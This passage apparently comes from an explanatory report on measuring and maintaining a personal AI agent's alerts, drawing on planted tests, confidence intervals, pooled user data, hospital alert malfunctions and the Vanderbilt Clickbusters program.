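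Missed events are the hardest to count because the agent's list of alerts doesn't contain them. The company can look for late fees and missed appointments, and have a reviewer check a random sample of the events the agent didn't report. Complaints help, but in this pilot users complained 21 times while the agent missed 42 events, and some of those complaints may concern events that didn't matter.

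### Planted tests

The agent might plant a mistake by asking whether to pay a water bill that the user already paid last week, with the earlier payment visible on the screen. If the user approves, no money moves, and the software immediately explains that the request was a test and which detail revealed the mistake. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked much the same way.

The company can also plant events to test the software. For example, it can email a test account an invented bill for twice the usual amount and check that a question reaches the phone. This takes none of the user's attention, so the company can do it as often as it likes.

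Thirty tests give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. With 18 mistakes caught, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 75 percent. Using the costs from the section on thresholds, if the catch rate is 42 percent, the agent should ask about an earlier clinic appointment only when it is at least 88 percent sure that the user wants it. If the catch rate is 75 percent, 77 percent sure is enough. If 22 of 30 mistakes are then caught with a redesigned screen, chance could easily explain the improvement. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, the company would need about 370 tests. Even catching all 30 mistakes would be consistent with a true rate of about 90 percent.

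Thirty planted questions are too many for our user, who got 15 genuine ones during the month. The planted questions would triple the total and, at $2 of attention each, cost the user $60. They would also change the result, because someone who knows that two in three requests are fake will probably be suspicious of them all. One test per user per month is more reasonable, and the tests should count towards the interruption budget.

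Tests can damage trust too. A user who discovers that the agent sometimes sends false requests may doubt the real ones, or dismiss a real fraud warning as a test. The company should therefore never send fake emergency alerts. It should not send fake health alerts either, since one could start the cycle of checking.

Users should consent to being tested, because the agent works for them and a secret test would deceive them about their own money, but they don't need to know the dates. When setting up the agent, they could agree to a maximum number of tests a year on named subjects, such as bills and appointments, and keep the right to stop at any time. People who agree may be more careful than people who refuse, and knowing about the tests may make them more careful still, so the measured catch rate is probably higher than the rate among all users.

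### What pooling users gains and hides

A month of data from one person is too little to show much. Our user's true-alert share of 65 percent has a confidence interval from 43 to 82 percent. If their appropriate responses fell from 28 of 35 to 23 of 35 the next month, chance could explain the drop. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only after about three months at each rate, and by then the user might have ignored something important.

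Faults in rare alerts are harder to detect from a single user's data. Suppose the agent sends each user an average of two fraud warnings a year. Six months without a warning would not show that the alert is broken, because a working alert would send none in that time 37 percent of the time. With 10,000 users, the company would expect about 55 warnings a day, so a day with 27 would be a clear sign of a fault.

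The company can also use the pooled figures as a starting point for each person:

estimated rate = (user's appropriate responses + *m* × group rate) ÷ (user's responses + *m*)

Here *m* sets how much weight the group's rate gets, measured in responses. Suppose the group rate is 80 percent and *m* is 20. A new user who responds appropriately to 3 of the first 10 messages gets an estimate of 63 percent instead of 30 percent, because a low rate over ten messages could be chance. If the user's rate is still 30 percent after 100 messages, the estimate falls to 38 percent, and the agent should change how it deals with them.

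Pooling results across users can hide a group that the agent serves badly. Suppose 9,500 users with regular incomes have a true-alert share of 62 percent, and 500 freelancers have a share of 22 percent. If everyone gets the same number of alerts, the overall share is 60 percent, which looks fine. Kwong and colleagues checked their kidney model separately by sex, affected side, ultrasound machine and postal area for this reason. A company that offers a personal agent could do the same for users who have irregular incomes, take several medicines or have nobody to name as a backup.

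The average can also improve because unhappy users leave. When someone who ignored the agent's messages disconnects it, the appropriate response rate among the remaining users goes up. The company should count people who leave or turn off alerts, and ask them why. Most of this monitoring needs only counts, which the agent can send without the text of anyone's mail.

### Alerts that stop working

An alert that worked at launch can break later without anyone noticing. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four such cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. They estimated the effect of the malfunctions by comparing the actual number of alerts with the expected number.

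| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's code changed, but the alert still looked for the old one. | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident. | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
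| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade introduced a fault. | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | An outside service that classified drugs failed after a restart. | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so far fewer people were affected than the number of alerts suggests. Users quickly reported the extra alerts, some of which were absurd. For example, the upgraded system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy.

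The missing alerts went unreported for years. Thyroid alerts declined gradually because patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code and still triggered them. A researcher discovered the fault by chance when the alert failed to appear for several test patients during a demonstration. The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and saw the gap in the lead alert, which someone had since repaired without recording the fix.

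The team also surveyed 29 hospital information chiefs, 27 of whom had seen at least one malfunction. Software upgrades and changed codes were the most common causes, with 18 mentions each. Twenty-four of the chiefs had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, while only six had found any by reviewing performance reports. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common such faults are. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns across organizations and record systems.

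Our user is even less likely than a doctor to notice a missing alert. If an update to the watch renames the field for heart rhythm, the agent may stop receiving readings, and the user will assume their heart is fine. The agent should check that data is still arriving and tell the user when it isn't: "I haven't received any readings from your watch since Tuesday."

### Maintaining alerts

Hospitals also keep alerts that work as designed but no longer help anyone. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a program Vanderbilt University Medical Center used to address this problem. The hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared about 488,000 times a week, and clinicians accepted 1.5 percent of them.

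In two three-month rounds in 2020, 24 staff members, mostly clinicians trained to customize the records software, each picked alerts to review. They checked how each alert worked, how often users accepted it, why it was created and whether the medical evidence still supported it. They also read the comments users left when dismissing it and wrote to the people who saw it most. After discussing any changes with the people affected, they tested the new version and monitored the results. Reviewers earned points, and the winners received a trophy and gift cards.

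McCoy and colleagues reviewed 84 alerts, turned off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. This cut the weekly number of alerts by about 71,000, or roughly 15 percent. More than half of the reduction came from one unnecessary alert about chronic care, which a primary care doctor without special software training had chosen to review. They measured the number of alerts, not whether clinicians paid more attention to the remaining ones or whether patients did better.

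The organizers spent about 120 hours preparing, and participants spent from two to more than 20 hours. Software can do some of this work. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Vanderbilt researchers used past responses to alerts to suggest narrower conditions for triggering them, and the suggestions that experts approved would have removed 9.3 percent of alerts.

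There is less evidence on how to organize this work over the long term. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership and a way to retire old models, but little direct evidence of how organizations do either. Still, the hospital cases suggest four rules for an agent's alerts:

- Every alert has an owner, a named person at the company who receives its figures and complaints about it.
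- Every alert has a review date. Vanderbilt's informatics team reviews each of its alerts once or twice a year, and a new alert probably needs its first review after a month.
- The owner writes down a condition for removal before launch.
- The company retests every alert after each model update.

A high override rate should not be the condition for removing an alert. For a warning about billing errors, the owner could move the alert to the digest when fewer than 20 percent of its warnings are correct, which is the threshold from the section on thresholds. If the pilot shows that a correct warning saves $40 on average instead of $10, the threshold falls to 5 percent.

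Retests should cover old alerts as well as new ones, since Brigham and Women's Hospital did not routinely check whether editing one rule had broken others. Wright and colleagues also recommend having someone other than an alert's builder test it. A changed prompt, permission or connected app can alter an agent's behavior as much as a new model can, so each should also trigger a retest.

For our agent, the company can keep a few hundred past events, with permission, and record the right response to each. A new model must refuse every action on the "never" list before testing continues. It then runs silently beside the old model for a week. If the new model would pay a bill that the old one would have asked about, the alert's owner reviews the case before the update reaches any users.
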